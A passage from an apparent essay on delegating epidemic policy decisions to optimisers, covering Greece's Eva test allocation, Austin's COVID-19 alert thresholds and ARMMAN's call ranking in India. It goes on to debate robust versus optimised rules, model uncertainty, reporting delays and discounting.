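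The same government, using the same prevalence estimates, therefore delegated the allocation of tests to Eva but kept decisions about grey-listing for itself. Everyone involved could agree that finding more infected travellers with a given number of tests was better, but there was no such agreement on how many tourists to give up for each infection avoided. Grey-listing was also harder to correct, because travellers needed a week's notice of any change, whereas Eva could reallocate tests the next day.

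Officials seem to have used the recommendations well. Public case data might have led Greece to grey-list countries nine days later than it did. Bastani and colleagues estimate that acting earlier kept out additional infected travellers equal to 6.7% of those Eva caught. This estimate is less certain than the testing results because it depends on models of how many people would have come and how many would have been infected.

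### Austin's alert stages

Austin used an optimiser for something much closer to a lockdown decision. In May 2020 the city adopted an alert system with stages that ran from light precautions to a stay-at-home order. In *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021) explain how they calculated the thresholds for moving between stages. The city's mayor, Steve Adler, co-wrote the paper.

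The trigger for moving between four stages of restrictions was the seven-day average of new COVID-19 hospital admissions. Confirmed cases were less suitable because they depended on how many people got tested, and deaths came too late because a fatal case lasted three weeks on average. The optimiser searched for the thresholds with the lowest social and economic cost, counting each day as 1 unit in the mildest stage, 10 in the next, 100 in the third and 1,000 in the strictest. It could only choose thresholds that kept COVID-19 patients within Austin's 331 intensive-care beds in at least 95% of 300 simulated epidemics. For the year from October 2020, the best thresholds were 10, 20 and 120 admissions a day.

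Yang and colleagues compared these thresholds with four other policies in 300 new simulations:

| Policy | Chance of running out of intensive-care beds | Median days in the strictest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised, four stages | 2.7% | 14 |
| Optimised, two stages | 1.7% | 65 |
| Optimised, four stages, but to protect total hospital beds and not intensive care | 20% | 0 |
| Thresholds based on France's system | 38% | 39 |
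| Thresholds proposed by the Harvard Global Health Institute | 0% | 42 |

The optimised policies had an advantage over the French and Harvard thresholds because the simulations came from the same model that the optimiser used. Optimised timing can be fragile when the model is wrong, as the next section explains.

Agreement on the goal was a political achievement. American governments were fighting over COVID-19 restrictions in the spring of 2020, and Yang and colleagues wanted a system that city, state and federal authorities could all accept. After the scenes in hospitals in Italy and New York, nearly everyone agreed that the city should keep its hospitals from being overwhelmed and otherwise restrict people as little as possible. Agreement was easier because the objective put no price on a death. Setting the cost of a day in the strictest stage at 1,000 units was still a value judgement,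 but it attracted less attention.

Officials kept more control than the word "trigger" suggests. A task force of elected leaders, health officials, hospital executives and scientists oversaw the system. When admissions passed the threshold for Stage 4 in July 2021, the City of Austin said that health officials "confirm the trend before moving stages". The threshold for Stage 5, by then the strictest stage, was a range of 50 to 90 admissions, depending on how fast they were rising, according to KVUE's *Austin is in Stage 5. What does that mean?*. Before moving to Stage 5 that August, officials also looked at intensive-care numbers, the share of tests that were positive and how fast cases were doubling. The measures they then announced were recommendations. Austin's system was therefore closer to advice with a strong default than to full delegation.

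People also had to keep the rule up to date. In October 2020 Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of intensive-care beds available for COVID-19 from 331 to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. Yang and colleagues ran the optimiser again and found that the city should enter the two strictest stages earlier. To avoid undermining public trust, the city waited until hospital numbers had begun to rise before announcing the change. It entered the strictest stage on 23 December, and the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care peaked in January just below 200. Under the thresholds designed for 331 beds, the peak might well have been higher. The episode also weakens the argument that a fixed rule publicly commits officials, since for a time the public did not know that the thresholds were about to change.

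The Delta variant forced another revision. By October 2021 the thresholds between the city's five stages were 5, 15, 30 and 50 admissions. *Projections for Variants of Concern under Austin's COVID-19 Staged-Alert System* (Arslan, Morton and colleagues, 2021) tested these thresholds on a model in which Delta spread 1.65 times as easily as earlier variants and people with symptoms were 80% more likely to be hospitalised. In 3.67% of simulations, admissions fell far enough for the city to relax to Stage 1, and a rapid surge followed each time. Lowering the threshold for Stage 1 from five admissions to zero prevented these surges.

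The following month, the modellers and city health officials proposed a less drastic change in *Projections for Austin's COVID-19 Staged Alert System* (Arslan, Morton and colleagues, 2021). The proposal kept the hospital thresholds but also required fewer than 10 reported cases per 100,000 people over seven days before the city could relax to Stage 2, and fewer than 5 before Stage 1. They trusted case counts more as a wave faded, when the city seemed to detect a larger share of infections. The city adopted both limits and added case thresholds for the higher stages, according to the City of Austin's *Prior to Holidays, Austin Public Health updates Risk-Based Guidelines*. The modellers had published their test of the thresholds three months after Delta became dominant in Texas, after the city had already been through its Delta wave.

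Yang and colleagues point to Austin's low death rate as a sign that the system worked. By 22 March 2021 the county had recorded 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, against 161 in Texas as a whole, 120 in Houston's county and 143 in Dallas's. These figures are not adjusted for age, income, health, crowded housing or how many people could work from home. A younger or richer city would have had fewer deaths under any policy, and its residents might have been more cautious even without the alerts. Nobody knows how many people would have died in Austin without the system. The intensive-care figures are more relevant, because the designers aimed to protect intensive care, but they also come from a single city, with no comparison.

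### Choosing whom to call in India

The evidence from India is stronger, because researchers there ran randomised trials. ARMMAN counts a mother as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one automated message for more than 30 seconds. Its algorithm uses past records to estimate how likely each mother is to start or stop listening, with and without a call from a health worker. It then ranks the mothers by how much a call now would add to their future listening, a score known as the Whittle index. Mothers who usually come back on their own rank low, as do those whom a call would probably not persuade.

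*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) reports a seven-week test of this ranking on 23,003 mothers. One group received calls chosen by the algorithm, a second received calls in order of enrolment, and a third received calls only if they asked for them. Health workers made about 225 calls a week to each of the first two groups and did not know which group a mother belonged to.

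The researchers measured the fall in listening in each group by adding up the weekly drops in the number of engaged mothers. The total was 1,944 in the group without calls. The algorithm's calls prevented 622 of these drops, or 32%, while calls in order of enrolment prevented 101. The difference between the algorithm and no calls was statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.044). The difference between the algorithm and calls in order of enrolment, which matters more for delegation, was not significant (p = 0.098).

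ARMMAN put the system into regular use in April 2022. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had reached more than 350,000 mothers by the time the research project ended in 2025. At the start of each week, the software automatically sends health workers a list of mothers to call. Verma and colleagues say that the system made health workers more effective and did not replace them. Health workers do still hold the conversations, but ARMMAN has delegated the choice of whom to call to the software.

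A later trial, with 9,000 mothers, compared two ways of training the algorithm. The older method trains it to predict each mother's behaviour accurately, while the newer one trains it directly to choose a list of calls that leads to more listening. The newer method reduced drops in engagement by 31% compared with no calls. The older method reduced them by only 10%, down from 32% in the first trial, so a method's benefit can vary a lot between groups of mothers.

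More listening is useful only if it improves health. *Beyond Listenership* (2025) also reports a study that interviewed 1,554 women three months after their due date. Some had received calls, and the others were similar women the algorithm would have picked but nobody called. Of the women who had received calls, 31% were still taking calcium pills, compared with 24% of the others (p = 0.041). For iron pills the figures were 28% and 23%, which Verma and colleagues call a significant improvement even though the p-value was 0.098. The interviews also covered other health topics, and with enough questions a few differences will look significant by chance. The study compared calls with no calls, so it cannot show whether the algorithm chose better than health workers would have.

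The objective also affects who gets help. Mate and colleagues sorted mothers into 40 groups with similar listening patterns. In the first week, the algorithm selected mothers from only four groups, mainly those with a good chance of responding, while calling in order of enrolment reached mothers from 20. The algorithm's selection is efficient if the goal is to maximise total listening, but it may be wrong if the goal is to reach the mothers in most difficulty.

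### When delegation makes sense

The Greek and Indian systems suggest four conditions under which officials can safely give up case-by-case approval and rely on their other means of control:

1. The decisions are frequent and similar. One odd choice may be bad luck, but a fault that affects thousands of choices shows up in the records. High frequency also makes individual approval expensive.
2. Each decision is reversible, or at least small. ARMMAN can call a mother next week if it missed her this week. An infected traveller who slips through can't be recalled, but one missed test is a small part of the whole programme.
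3. Feedback is fast. The harm from a fault is roughly the harm it does per day multiplied by the days until someone notices and corrects it. Eva's test results came back within two days, and ARMMAN can see every week who is listening.
4. People agree on the objective. Otherwise the algorithm settles a dispute that officials should have settled, and nobody can say whether it is doing well.

Even then, officials should keep the power to approve decisions if they would catch enough errors to justify the delay. A later section covers how often reviewers improve a decision and how often they make a good one worse.

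A national lockdown meets none of the conditions well. A government makes perhaps a handful of such decisions a year, and each comes at a different point in the epidemic, with different levels of immunity and perhaps a new variant. The government can lift a lockdown within days, but doing so does not bring back lost schooling, closed businesses or people who died because it acted late.

Feedback is also slow. If infections double every 11 days and a mistake becomes clear only when deaths rise three weeks later, the outbreak will have grown almost fourfold by then. Even then, a country that locks down everywhere at once has no comparison group for judging what the lockdown achieved. People also disagree deeply about the objective, and in the Paris model, changing the weights moved the recommendation from permanent lockdown to no lockdown.

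Austin falls in between. Its leaders had agreed on a goal and could watch hospital admissions daily, but they changed stages only a few times a year, and each change affected the whole city. With so few decisions, the only argument for delegation is that it helps resist delay and pressure. But delay and pressure are worst for large, disputed decisions, which are also the ones that least meet the four conditions.

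Supporters of delegation could answer with a compromise in which a restriction takes effect automatically when admissions cross the threshold, unless the responsible official cancels it and publishes the reasons. Officials would keep the power to stop a mistake but could no longer delay by doing nothing. This works only if the threshold is roughly right.

### The advice-only reply

People who think algorithms should only advise can argue that Greece's use of Eva fits their view. On their account, Greek officials had already made the real decision, which was to use scarce tests to find as many infected travellers as possible, and the program merely carried it out. Officials also made the grey-listing decisions, which involved a choice between health and tourism.

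This reply is fair, but it makes the view much weaker. If choosing which travellers to test and which mothers to call counts as carrying out a decision, then "never replace decision-makers" allows a lot of automation. The line between policy and its execution is also hard to draw. Each call that ARMMAN makes is minor, but a year of calls that mostly go to women who respond easily amounts to a policy on who gets help, even if no one chose it.

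A better argument for the advice-only view is that the delegated systems needed a lot of human attention. Eva's designers met Greek officials and scientists twice a week and regularly adjusted the program so that it kept testing travellers from low-risk countries. Ministries also used Eva's estimates to position mobile testing units and adjust social distancing rules within Greece. An official who approved a system for allocating airport tests could later find it influencing restrictions on a Greek island. The limits on a delegated system therefore have to cover what other offices may do with its output.

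The two sides still disagree about Austin's practice of confirming a trend before changing stage. The county's average reached 50 admissions a day, the bottom of the Stage 5 range, at the end of July 2021, but officials did not announce the move until 5 August, according to Community Impact's *Austin-Travis County officially moves to Stage 5 coronavirus risk* (2021). By then the average had risen to 67. A supporter of delegation would blame the confirmation step for the delay. Someone who wants officials to decide would call it a sensible check that the rise was real before asking the city to change its behaviour. Settling the disagreement would require knowing how many false alarms such checks prevent and how many people fall ill while officials make them.

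## The view that simple, robust rules are safer than optimised policies

Some people argue that when nobody knows which model is right, it is a mistake to search for the best policy, and governments should look for one that does tolerably well under many different models. They doubt that the policy with the best score in a model is worth having, an assumption shared by people who want optimisers to advise and people who would delegate decisions to them.

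Part of their case is statistical. Suppose an optimiser compares 1,000 lockdown schedules, and the model's prediction for each is wrong by some random amount. The schedule with the best score will probably be one whose prediction was too favourable, so it will tend to do worse in practice than predicted. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. A committee that compares a dozen schedules usually has a milder form of the problem, because with fewer predictions there is less chance that one is far too favourable.

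The rest of the case concerns what happens when officials carry out an optimal policy slightly wrong.

### A lockdown with perfect timing

Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, considered a government that can restrict contact only once and for a limited time. It wants to keep the peak of the epidemic (the largest share of people infectious at any one time) as low as possible, because that is when hospitals are under most strain. They used the SIR model, the compartmental model without an exposed group (R is the recovered share):

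dS/dt = −b(t)βSI

dI/dt = b(t)βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The government controls only b(t), which is 1 when there are no restrictions and 0 when restrictions stop all transmission. The default values resemble early COVID-19. People stay infectious for 14 days on average, so γ is 1/14 per day, and each infects three others when nobody is immune. This last number is the basic reproduction number, R₀, and equals β/γ. Without restrictions, the peak is

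1 − 1/R₀ − (ln R₀)/R₀

which comes to 30% of the population when R₀ is 3.

A government that locks down too early leaves almost everyone susceptible, so a large second wave follows when the restrictions end. If it waits too long, infections are already near their peak. Morris and colleagues proved that the best policy has two phases. In the first, the government continuously adjusts restrictions so that each infectious person infects exactly one other, which keeps the number of infectious people level while the number of susceptible people falls. In the second, it stops all transmission until the period allowed for restrictions ends. With 28 days of restrictions, this policy reduces the peak to about 14%.

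No government could adjust daily life this precisely, so Morris and colleagues also tested two simpler policies. Restrictions held at one strength for 28 days did almost as well as the optimum, provided that their strength and starting date were optimised. A 28-day lockdown that stopped all transmission did a little worse, with a peak of about 16%.

All three policies depend heavily on the starting date. Morris and colleagues show the effect of mistiming in graphs, and solving their equations with the default values gives these approximate peaks:

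| 28-day policy | One week early | On time | One week late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal two-phase policy | 21% | 14% | 24% |
| Total lockdown | 23% | 16% | 26% |

The peak under a late lockdown is the share of people infectious on the day it starts. On the ideal starting date this is 16%, but infections are growing so fast that it reaches 26% a week later. Starting early does less harm because the second wave that follows is smaller than the peak under a late lockdown and comes later, when hospitals may have more beds and doctors may have better treatments.

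Total lockdown is the simplest of the three policies to describe, but it does worst when it starts late, so simplicity alone does not make a policy safe. Morris and colleagues found that weak, lasting measures give more protection. If a government reduces transmission by 25% throughout the epidemic, R₀ falls to 2.25 and the formula gives a peak of just under 20%, lower than any of the mistimed policies in the table. Adding these measures to a short lockdown helps little when the lockdown starts on time, but a lot when it starts late.

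Morris and colleagues therefore advise governments to act early, slow the epidemic and choose the stricter measure when in doubt. They conclude, "Naive optimization is dangerous. Real-world policy must emphasize robustness, not efficiency."

The word "naive" matters because the optimum is fragile as a result of being calculated for a government that knows the right date and acts on it. An optimiser designed to allow for a timing error of a week in either direction would start the intervention earlier, or add lasting measures if those were available. The comparison also leaves out the harm restrictions cause. A 25% cut in contact for the whole epidemic could do more harm than four weeks of lockdown, and a government would have to weigh that harm against the harm from the epidemic.

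### Choosing the policy with the smallest regret

A government that accepts the case for robustness still needs a way to choose. The economist Charles Manski (2020), in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, starts from the fact that one policy may be best if one model is right and another policy best if a different model is right. No policy is then optimal in every case, and the government needs some other standard. One option is to give each model a probability and choose the policy with the best average result. Manski has mostly used a different standard, called minimax regret. The regret of a policy under a given model is

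regret = cost of the policy − lowest cost of any available policy under the same model

The government finds the largest regret of each policy across all the plausible models and chooses the policy for which this figure is smallest.

Suppose a government must choose between a precisely timed lockdown and weaker restrictions that last for months. It has three plausible models, which differ in how fast the disease spreads. The costs, in billions of euros, include those of illness and of the restrictions.

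| Model | Cost of timed lockdown | Cost of lasting restrictions | Regret of timed lockdown | Regret of lasting restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow spread | 9 | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Medium spread | 12 | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Fast spread | 30 | 21 | 9 | 0 |
| Average | 17 | 18 | 3 | 4 |
| Largest | 30 | 21 | 9 | 6 |

If the three models are equally likely, the timed lockdown costs less on average, at €17 billion against €18 billion for lasting restrictions. But its largest regret is €9 billion, compared with €6 billion for lasting restrictions, which makes them the robust choice. By choosing them, the government accepts a €1 billion higher average cost to avoid a €9 billion mistake if the disease spreads fast.

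The timed lockdown does better on average as long as the chance of fast spread is below 40%. Early in an epidemic, officials may have no good reason to put that chance at 20% rather than 50%. Minimax regret is attractive because they can use it without estimating that chance.

Officials who do not want to assign probabilities still have to decide which models are plausible and how to compare policies across them, and either choice can reverse the recommendation. Suppose they add a fourth model in which the outbreak dies out by itself. The timed lockdown then never happens and costs nothing, while the lasting restrictions cost €10 billion for no benefit. The largest regret of the lasting restrictions rises to €10 billion, and the timed lockdown becomes the robust choice. A government that compared only the worst possible costs (a standard called maximin) would still prefer the lasting restrictions,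 because maximin ignores the money wasted on a precaution when the threat is mild.

Robust decision-making applies the idea of regret on a much larger scale. In *Reopening California*, Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues (2021) tested 78 rules for tightening and relaxing COVID-19 restrictions in 20,000 simulated futures. The futures differed in factors such as how well vaccines blocked transmission, how many people accepted them and how easily new variants spread. The researchers calculated regret separately for deaths and for days under restrictions, so they did not need to put a price on a death. They judged each rule by the 75th percentile of its regret, the level it stayed at or below in three-quarters of the futures, which keeps a few extreme futures from deciding the result.

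The baseline rule was close to California's actual plan. It imposed the strictest measures whenever about 1 person in 1,200 was infected, and this threshold never changed. Its regret was 12 deaths per 100,000 people and 238 days of restrictions. A second rule imposed the strictest measures at half that level of infection until 4 July 2021, then switched to the baseline threshold. Its regret was only 6 deaths per 100,000, with two more days of restrictions. Another rule began with a threshold four times as strict as the baseline and relaxed it to a tenth of its initial strictness in late September. It did better on both deaths and restrictions, with 5 deaths per 100,000 and 225 days.

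Nascimento de Lima and colleagues explain that vaccinating the most vulnerable people first makes the average infection less deadly over time, so a fixed threshold is too loose at the start and too strict later. All the fixed thresholds except the strictest and the most relaxed were worse than some other rule on both deaths and days.

This is a problem for the view that simple rules are robust because they are simple. The fixed threshold was the simplest kind of rule in the study, and rules with one extra instruction performed better. Finding those rules took 1.56 million simulations, and Austin's easily understood alert thresholds also came from an optimiser. The disagreement is really about whether to search for the best result under the most believable model or an acceptable result under many models. Even the second approach can miss errors shared by all the futures it tests, and California's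 20,000 futures all came from the same epidemic model with different settings.

### Distrust of the models themselves

Some critics think problems arise before anyone chooses a policy. *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) argues that modellers present their results with too much confidence and that politicians use models to avoid responsibility. Its best-known example is Imperial College London's prediction in March 2020 that 510,000 people in the United Kingdom would die if the government did nothing. When the modellers varied a single input, they got a range of 410,000 to 550,000. Varying all the uncertain inputs at once would probably have given a wider range.

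Manski criticises the same Imperial report for recommending a policy after considering only the health system. The report acknowledged that suppressing the virus would have enormous social and economic costs, but did not estimate them. It also assumed what share of households would comply with each measure, without justifying the figures. According to media coverage at the time, the report helped change policy in Britain and the United States.

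Saltelli and colleagues also warn against adding detail to make a model more realistic. Each new part needs more inputs, and the errors in those inputs can accumulate until the predictions are useless. The US government assessed a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain with a model made of 286 smaller ones. One essential input, the time water takes to seep down to the waste, was uncertain by a factor of 1,000, so the other detail added little. Saltelli said in Real World Data Science's *I would like modellers to be less ambitious in developing monster models* (2023) that he had worried during the pandemic that people attached too much certainty to the numbers and overlooked how the choice of numbers biased the message.

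Saltelli and colleagues do not want governments to give up models. They praise weather forecasting, where modellers have checked millions of predictions against what happened and users understand that a forecast can be wrong. Models of epidemic policy have had no comparable test, because a country follows only one policy at a time. Saltelli and colleagues would therefore use these models to explore questions rather than answer them. Optimisers are poorly suited to this because they are designed to return an answer.

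Modellers can reply that they know how to measure uncertainty and that doing so improves their advice. *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies* compares four ways of leaving lockdown in an agent-based model. Contact tracing had the best chance of keeping intensive-care patients within the limit of 109 beds per million people, but it was also more likely than two of the other strategies to produce a peak of over 400 patients per million. A single prediction for each strategy would have hidden this trade-off, and officials who saw the full range could reasonably disagree about which strategy to choose.

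Detail is sometimes necessary too. The California study attributes its main finding to differences between groups in their risk of death and in how soon they were vaccinated. A model that treated everyone alike might not have produced that finding. An official who refuses to use a model still has to guess what a lockdown will do, and nobody else can inspect the assumptions behind that guess.

### Correcting the timing with new data

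The government in Morris and colleagues' example chooses a starting date and then follows its plan. Engineers usually control machines with feedback instead, measuring the result at regular intervals and adjusting. A government that reviews its restrictions every week can tighten them if it started too late or lifted them too soon. Morris and colleagues accept that officials could limit the damage from bad timing if they could see the true state of the epidemic immediately.

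Officials see case reports instead, which arrive late and miss many infections. Beregi and Parag (2025), in *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time*, tested how much this matters. Their controller had three options: no restrictions, social distancing that halved transmission, and a lockdown that cut it by 80%. Each week, it used the latest case reports to simulate the next 12 days many times under each option. It then chose the option with the lowest expected penalty, which counted the restrictions themselves, any departure from a target number of new infections, and an extra amount for exceeding the target by more than half.

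They compared this controller with two simpler rules on simulated epidemics that resembled COVID-19. A threshold rule imposed a lockdown when reported cases rose above 2,500 a day and lifted it when they fell below 1,500. A fixed schedule alternated 45 days of lockdown with 9 days without lockdown, regardless of the data. They ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of average reporting delay and variability.

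The optimised controller usually controlled infections better than the threshold rule, with less spending on restrictions. It also coped with a new variant that raised R₀ from 3.5 to 4.5 partway through, because it kept re-estimating transmission from recent cases, whereas the fixed schedule cannot detect such a change.

Reporting delays harmed the controller's performance the most. Once reports arrived 10.5 to 14 days late on average, the fixed schedule could do better than the controller, depending on how much the delay varied from case to case. Variation helped the controller because some reports arrived quickly enough to give early warning. In the worst simulations, infections reached about 100 times the target. Missed infections did less harm, although the fixed schedule could also do better when the authorities detected very few cases and the share they detected changed unpredictably.

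Delays this long are realistic. Beregi and Parag cite estimates that delays for COVID-19 in Italy were 9 to 12 days and that French authorities detected 7% to 38% of infections. When they simulated an average delay of 10.5 days with heavy under-reporting, infections overshot the target about fivefold with weekly reviews and tenfold with fortnightly ones. For a disease like Ebola, which spreads more slowly, the overshoot was about threefold and fourfold. Feedback works best when the epidemic changes slowly relative to how quickly data arrive and how often the government meets.

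The result does not fully show that optimisation is better than thresholds, because the threshold rule could choose only between lockdown and nothing, while the controller could also use social distancing, which cost a fifteenth as much per day as lockdown. Some of the savings may have come from this extra option rather than the optimiser. A threshold system with several stages, like Austin's, would have been a fairer comparison. The controller also knew how much each measure reduced transmission on average, and people in the simulation did not change their behaviour in response to news or fatigue. On the other hand, health agencies often correct case data for delays, but Beregi and Parag did not, so a real controller might have had better information.

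Late data cause more trouble when a government is deciding whether to impose restrictions than when it is deciding whether to lift them. Parag, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data*, show why with a short calculation. Suppose a government wants to act when infections cross a certain level, but can see only reported cases. If ρ is the share of infections reported, τ the reporting delay and r the daily growth rate, it will act late by

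ln(1/ρ)/|r| + τ when infections are rising

ln(1/ρ)/|r| − τ when infections are falling

Suppose infections double every week, the authorities detect half of them, and reports take a week to arrive. Missed infections delay the signal by one week and late reports delay it by another, so the government acts two weeks late. When infections are halving every week, the two errors cancel, because under-reporting halves the count while late reports show last week's infections, which were twice as numerous.

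Parag and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave noisy data to the optimised controller. It started a COVID-19 lockdown two to four weeks later than it did with perfect data, but lifted it less than a week late. In the SIR example, a timing error of one week removed most of the benefit of a single lockdown. After a late start, feedback can still limit the damage by extending the lockdown, but it cannot undo the infections that have already happened.

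This gives supporters of simple rules a strong argument for using them at the start of an epidemic, when a cautious rule fixed in advance may be safer than waiting for an optimiser to detect the danger. The argument is much weaker when governments are lifting restrictions, because the data are more reliable by then and an optimiser may shorten the lockdown. Even at the start, however, a rule with a low threshold will sometimes lead a government to close schools for an outbreak that would have ended anyway. Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2018) point out in *Control fast or control smart* that some outbreaks die out on their own, and that waiting provides data that help officials target their measures.

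### What would settle the question

A fairer comparison would be a useful first step towards learning whether an optimised feedback policy beats a plain threshold in real use, which more simulations of the same kind will not show. Both policies would have the same measures available, modellers would tune both equally hard, and a separate team would test them on epidemic models that were not used to develop either policy.

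Health agencies could then run both policies in the background during a real epidemic, using the case reports available each day rather than the corrected figures published months later. This would show how often the two disagree and which would have triggered action sooner. If they hardly ever disagreed, a government might as well use the threshold, which the public can check for itself. If they often disagreed, the records would still not show which was right, because nobody would have seen the results of the policy that was not used.

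Finding that out requires different places to follow different policies. Manski proposes assigning regions to policies at random and moving more of them to the better policy as evidence accumulates. This approach, which he calls adaptive diversification, also protects a country from making the same mistake everywhere. He suggests that the American federal government could offer states incentives to take part. To test the threshold against the optimiser, some regions would follow one and some the other, and researchers would compare deaths, pressure on hospitals and days of restrictions. Travel between regions would make the differences harder to detect, and a country with only a dozen regions might need several waves to get a clear answer.

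The trial would also have to count what governments did when they departed from their assigned policy. In April 2020 California's governor published six criteria for changing the lockdown and promised to follow the science. According to *Relationship among state reopening policies, health outcomes and economic recovery*, the state then reopened while infections were rising, possibly because public support for the restrictions was fading. A threshold that is easy to explain and defend could do better in practice than an optimiser with better results in simulation, if officials are more likely to stick to it.

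## Whether optimisers handle long-term effects better than officials do

A fixed threshold responds to the present state of an epidemic. Supporters of optimisers say the models' main benefit is that they account for effects months away, which is why Colas and colleagues want governments to consult them. Officials find delayed effects hard to judge, but an optimiser accounts only for the effects its designers include, over the period they choose.

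### Why later effects are hard to judge

If a disease has a basic reproduction number of 2 and people stay infectious for a week on average, infections in the SIR model at first grow about twentyfold in three weeks. If 0.5% of those infected die, three weeks after infection, then ten deaths today mean that about 2,000 people caught the disease on this day three weeks ago and about 40,000 are catching it today. Three weeks from now, about 200 people will die in a single day, even if the government stops all transmission tonight.

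A second wave after restrictions end is also hard to foresee. It can happen whenever the immune share of the population is still below a threshold of 1 − 1/R₀, which is 50% here. *The Impact of Contact Structure and Mixing on Control Measures* notes that cities such as New York remained well below the expected threshold even after large COVID-19 outbreaks. An uncontrolled epidemic does not stop at the threshold, because many people are still infectious at that point and go on to infect others. The share of people who eventually catch the disease, z, is the solution of

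z = 1 − e^(−R₀z)

which is about 80% when R₀ is 2.

Suppose that 0.1% of a country's 10 million people are infectious, and that the government can restrict contact only for the next six months. It can do nothing, impose a strict lockdown that cuts transmission by 75%, or choose milder restrictions that cut it by 31%. When the six months are over, 100 infected travellers arrive. Solving the SIR equations gives these approximate results:

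| Policy for the first six months | Ever infected after 6 months | Resulting deaths | Ever infected after 18 months | Resulting deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 80% | 40,000 | 80% | 40,000 |
| Strict lockdown | 0.2% | 100 | 80% | 40,000 |
| Milder restrictions | 49% | 25,000 | 55% | 28,000 |

After six months, the strict lockdown seems to have kept deaths close to zero, and the milder restrictions look disastrous. After eighteen months, the lockdown has saved no lives, and the country has also suffered the harm it caused. The milder restrictions have saved about 12,000 lives, because a 31% cut slows the epidemic just enough for it to fade as half the population becomes immune.

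### When suppressing the first wave is the wrong aim

Handel, Longini and Antia (2006), in *What is the best control strategy for multiple infectious disease outbreaks?*, studied how to control repeated outbreaks of diseases such as SARS and pandemic influenza. They use "overshoot" to mean infections beyond the number needed to reach herd immunity. Weak measures allow a large overshoot in the first outbreak, while very strong ones leave so many people susceptible that the overshoot happens in a second outbreak. The best strategy brings the number of susceptible people down to the herd immunity threshold just as the first outbreak ends.

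A government could do this with constant restrictions, or by continually adjusting them so that each infectious person infects slightly more than one other on average. It could also wait until enough people were immune and then cut transmission as far as possible. Handel and colleagues found this last approach best for preventing drug resistance. *Ethical dilemma arises from optimizing interventions for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* reports a similar result for a disease with an R₀ of 1.5. A strong temporary intervention led to about as many infections as a weak one, or more, and did more social and economic harm.

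The best timing is not obvious either. Fung, Antia and Handel (2012), in *How to Minimize the Attack Rate during Multiple Influenza Outbreaks*, simulated two influenza outbreaks among adults and children, with control measures only in the first. Weak measures that lasted throughout the outbreak worked best if they began early, and strong ones if they began later. Short measures always worked better after a delay. Morris and colleagues advised acting early, but they wanted to lower the peak and allow for errors in timing, while Fung and colleagues wanted the fewest infections in total.

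An optimiser can also find policies that officials would probably never propose. In *Beyond just "flattening the curve"*, the best policy for an epidemic without a vaccine starts with a lockdown, eases gradually, then tightens moderately before the measures end. The late tightening prevents unnecessary infections beyond the threshold, but a minister would struggle to explain why rules were getting stricter shortly before being abolished.

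All these results depend on strong assumptions: that there is no vaccine, that the government cannot bring its measures back, and that infection gives lasting immunity. If everyone in the example received an effective vaccine during month six, the strict lockdown would save almost 40,000 lives compared with doing nothing, and the milder restrictions would let about 25,000 people die unnecessarily. England started vaccinating people against COVID-19 in December 2020, less than nine months after its first lockdown began. In the spring of 2020, an optimiser that assumed no vaccine could have recommended letting many people catch the disease when it was better to wait.

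Results also depend on whether a government can repeat its measures. *When should lockdown be implemented?* compares four strategies that let a government tighten restrictions more than once. Without a vaccine, a suppression strategy had the lowest overall burden of disease, but the government kept switching between partial and full lockdown and normal life never returned. A strategy of cautious easing needed only one full lockdown, after hospital numbers had reached a high first peak. So a government that can and will keep restrictions going can avoid the rebound in the table, but it has to accept the continuing disruption.

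### When immunity fades

If immunity fades, people can catch the disease again, so a government cannot rely on one wave to protect the population. *Waning Immunity and the Second Wave* (Giannitsarou, Kissler and Toxvaerd, 2020) calculated the best social distancing policy for the United States under this assumption. The policy reduced contact for about half a year, then relaxed slightly and continued permanently, because the disease never disappeared.

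*Optimizing infectious disease mitigation under dynamic conditions* (Müller, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that immunity fades. It finds that the best long-term policy is usually to do nothing if the disease is mild and, if it is severe, to keep restrictions just strong enough that each infectious person infects one other on average, for as long as the disease can spread. With an R₀ of 2, this means cutting transmission by half. The milder restrictions in the table, which work by letting half the population become immune, would seldom be best under these assumptions.

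Their seasonal example gives some idea of how much planning ahead helps. Transmission rose every winter, and the best policy tightened restrictions as it rose, before infections peaked. Its total cost was 24% lower than that of constant restrictions with the same average strength. Müller and colleagues contrast this with COVID-19, when most governments reacted to current infections.

However, they attribute that reactive approach partly to public fatigue and the difficulty of explaining restrictions before a wave is visible. A better forecast would not remove either problem. The optimiser also ran on perfect information about how transmission would change, which no government has.

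The benefit of acting early also depends on how one measures it. In another simulation, a week's delay at the start of a pandemic raised the share of people infected over 455 days from 5.16% to 5.55%. In Germany, that would mean about 300,000 more infections. But the total cost, including the cost of restrictions, rose by only 1.18%.

### How far ahead an optimiser counts

An optimiser's policy can be short-sighted even when its epidemic model predicts a second wave. The designers choose a horizon, the length of time over which the optimiser counts costs. They usually also choose a discount factor, d, between 0 and 1, which reduces the importance of later costs:

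total cost = c₀ + dc₁ + d²c₂ + … + dᴴc_H

c₀ is the cost in the current period, c₁ the cost in the next, and H the last period in the horizon. If the discount factor d is 1, every period counts equally. With weekly decisions and a d of 0.95, a cost one year away counts for 0.95⁵², or about 7%, of its full value. With a d of 0.99, it counts for about 59%.

In the two-wave example, this small difference reverses the recommendation. Suppose the optimiser minimises discounted deaths over eighteen months. With a weekly discount factor of 0.95, it recommends the strict lockdown, which scores about 5,000 compared with about 11,500 for the milder restrictions. At 0.99, it recommends the milder restrictions, which score about 23,000 compared with about 27,000 for the lockdown. The epidemic model predicts the same deaths for each policy in both cases, but the 0.95 factor gives most of the second wave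 very little weight.

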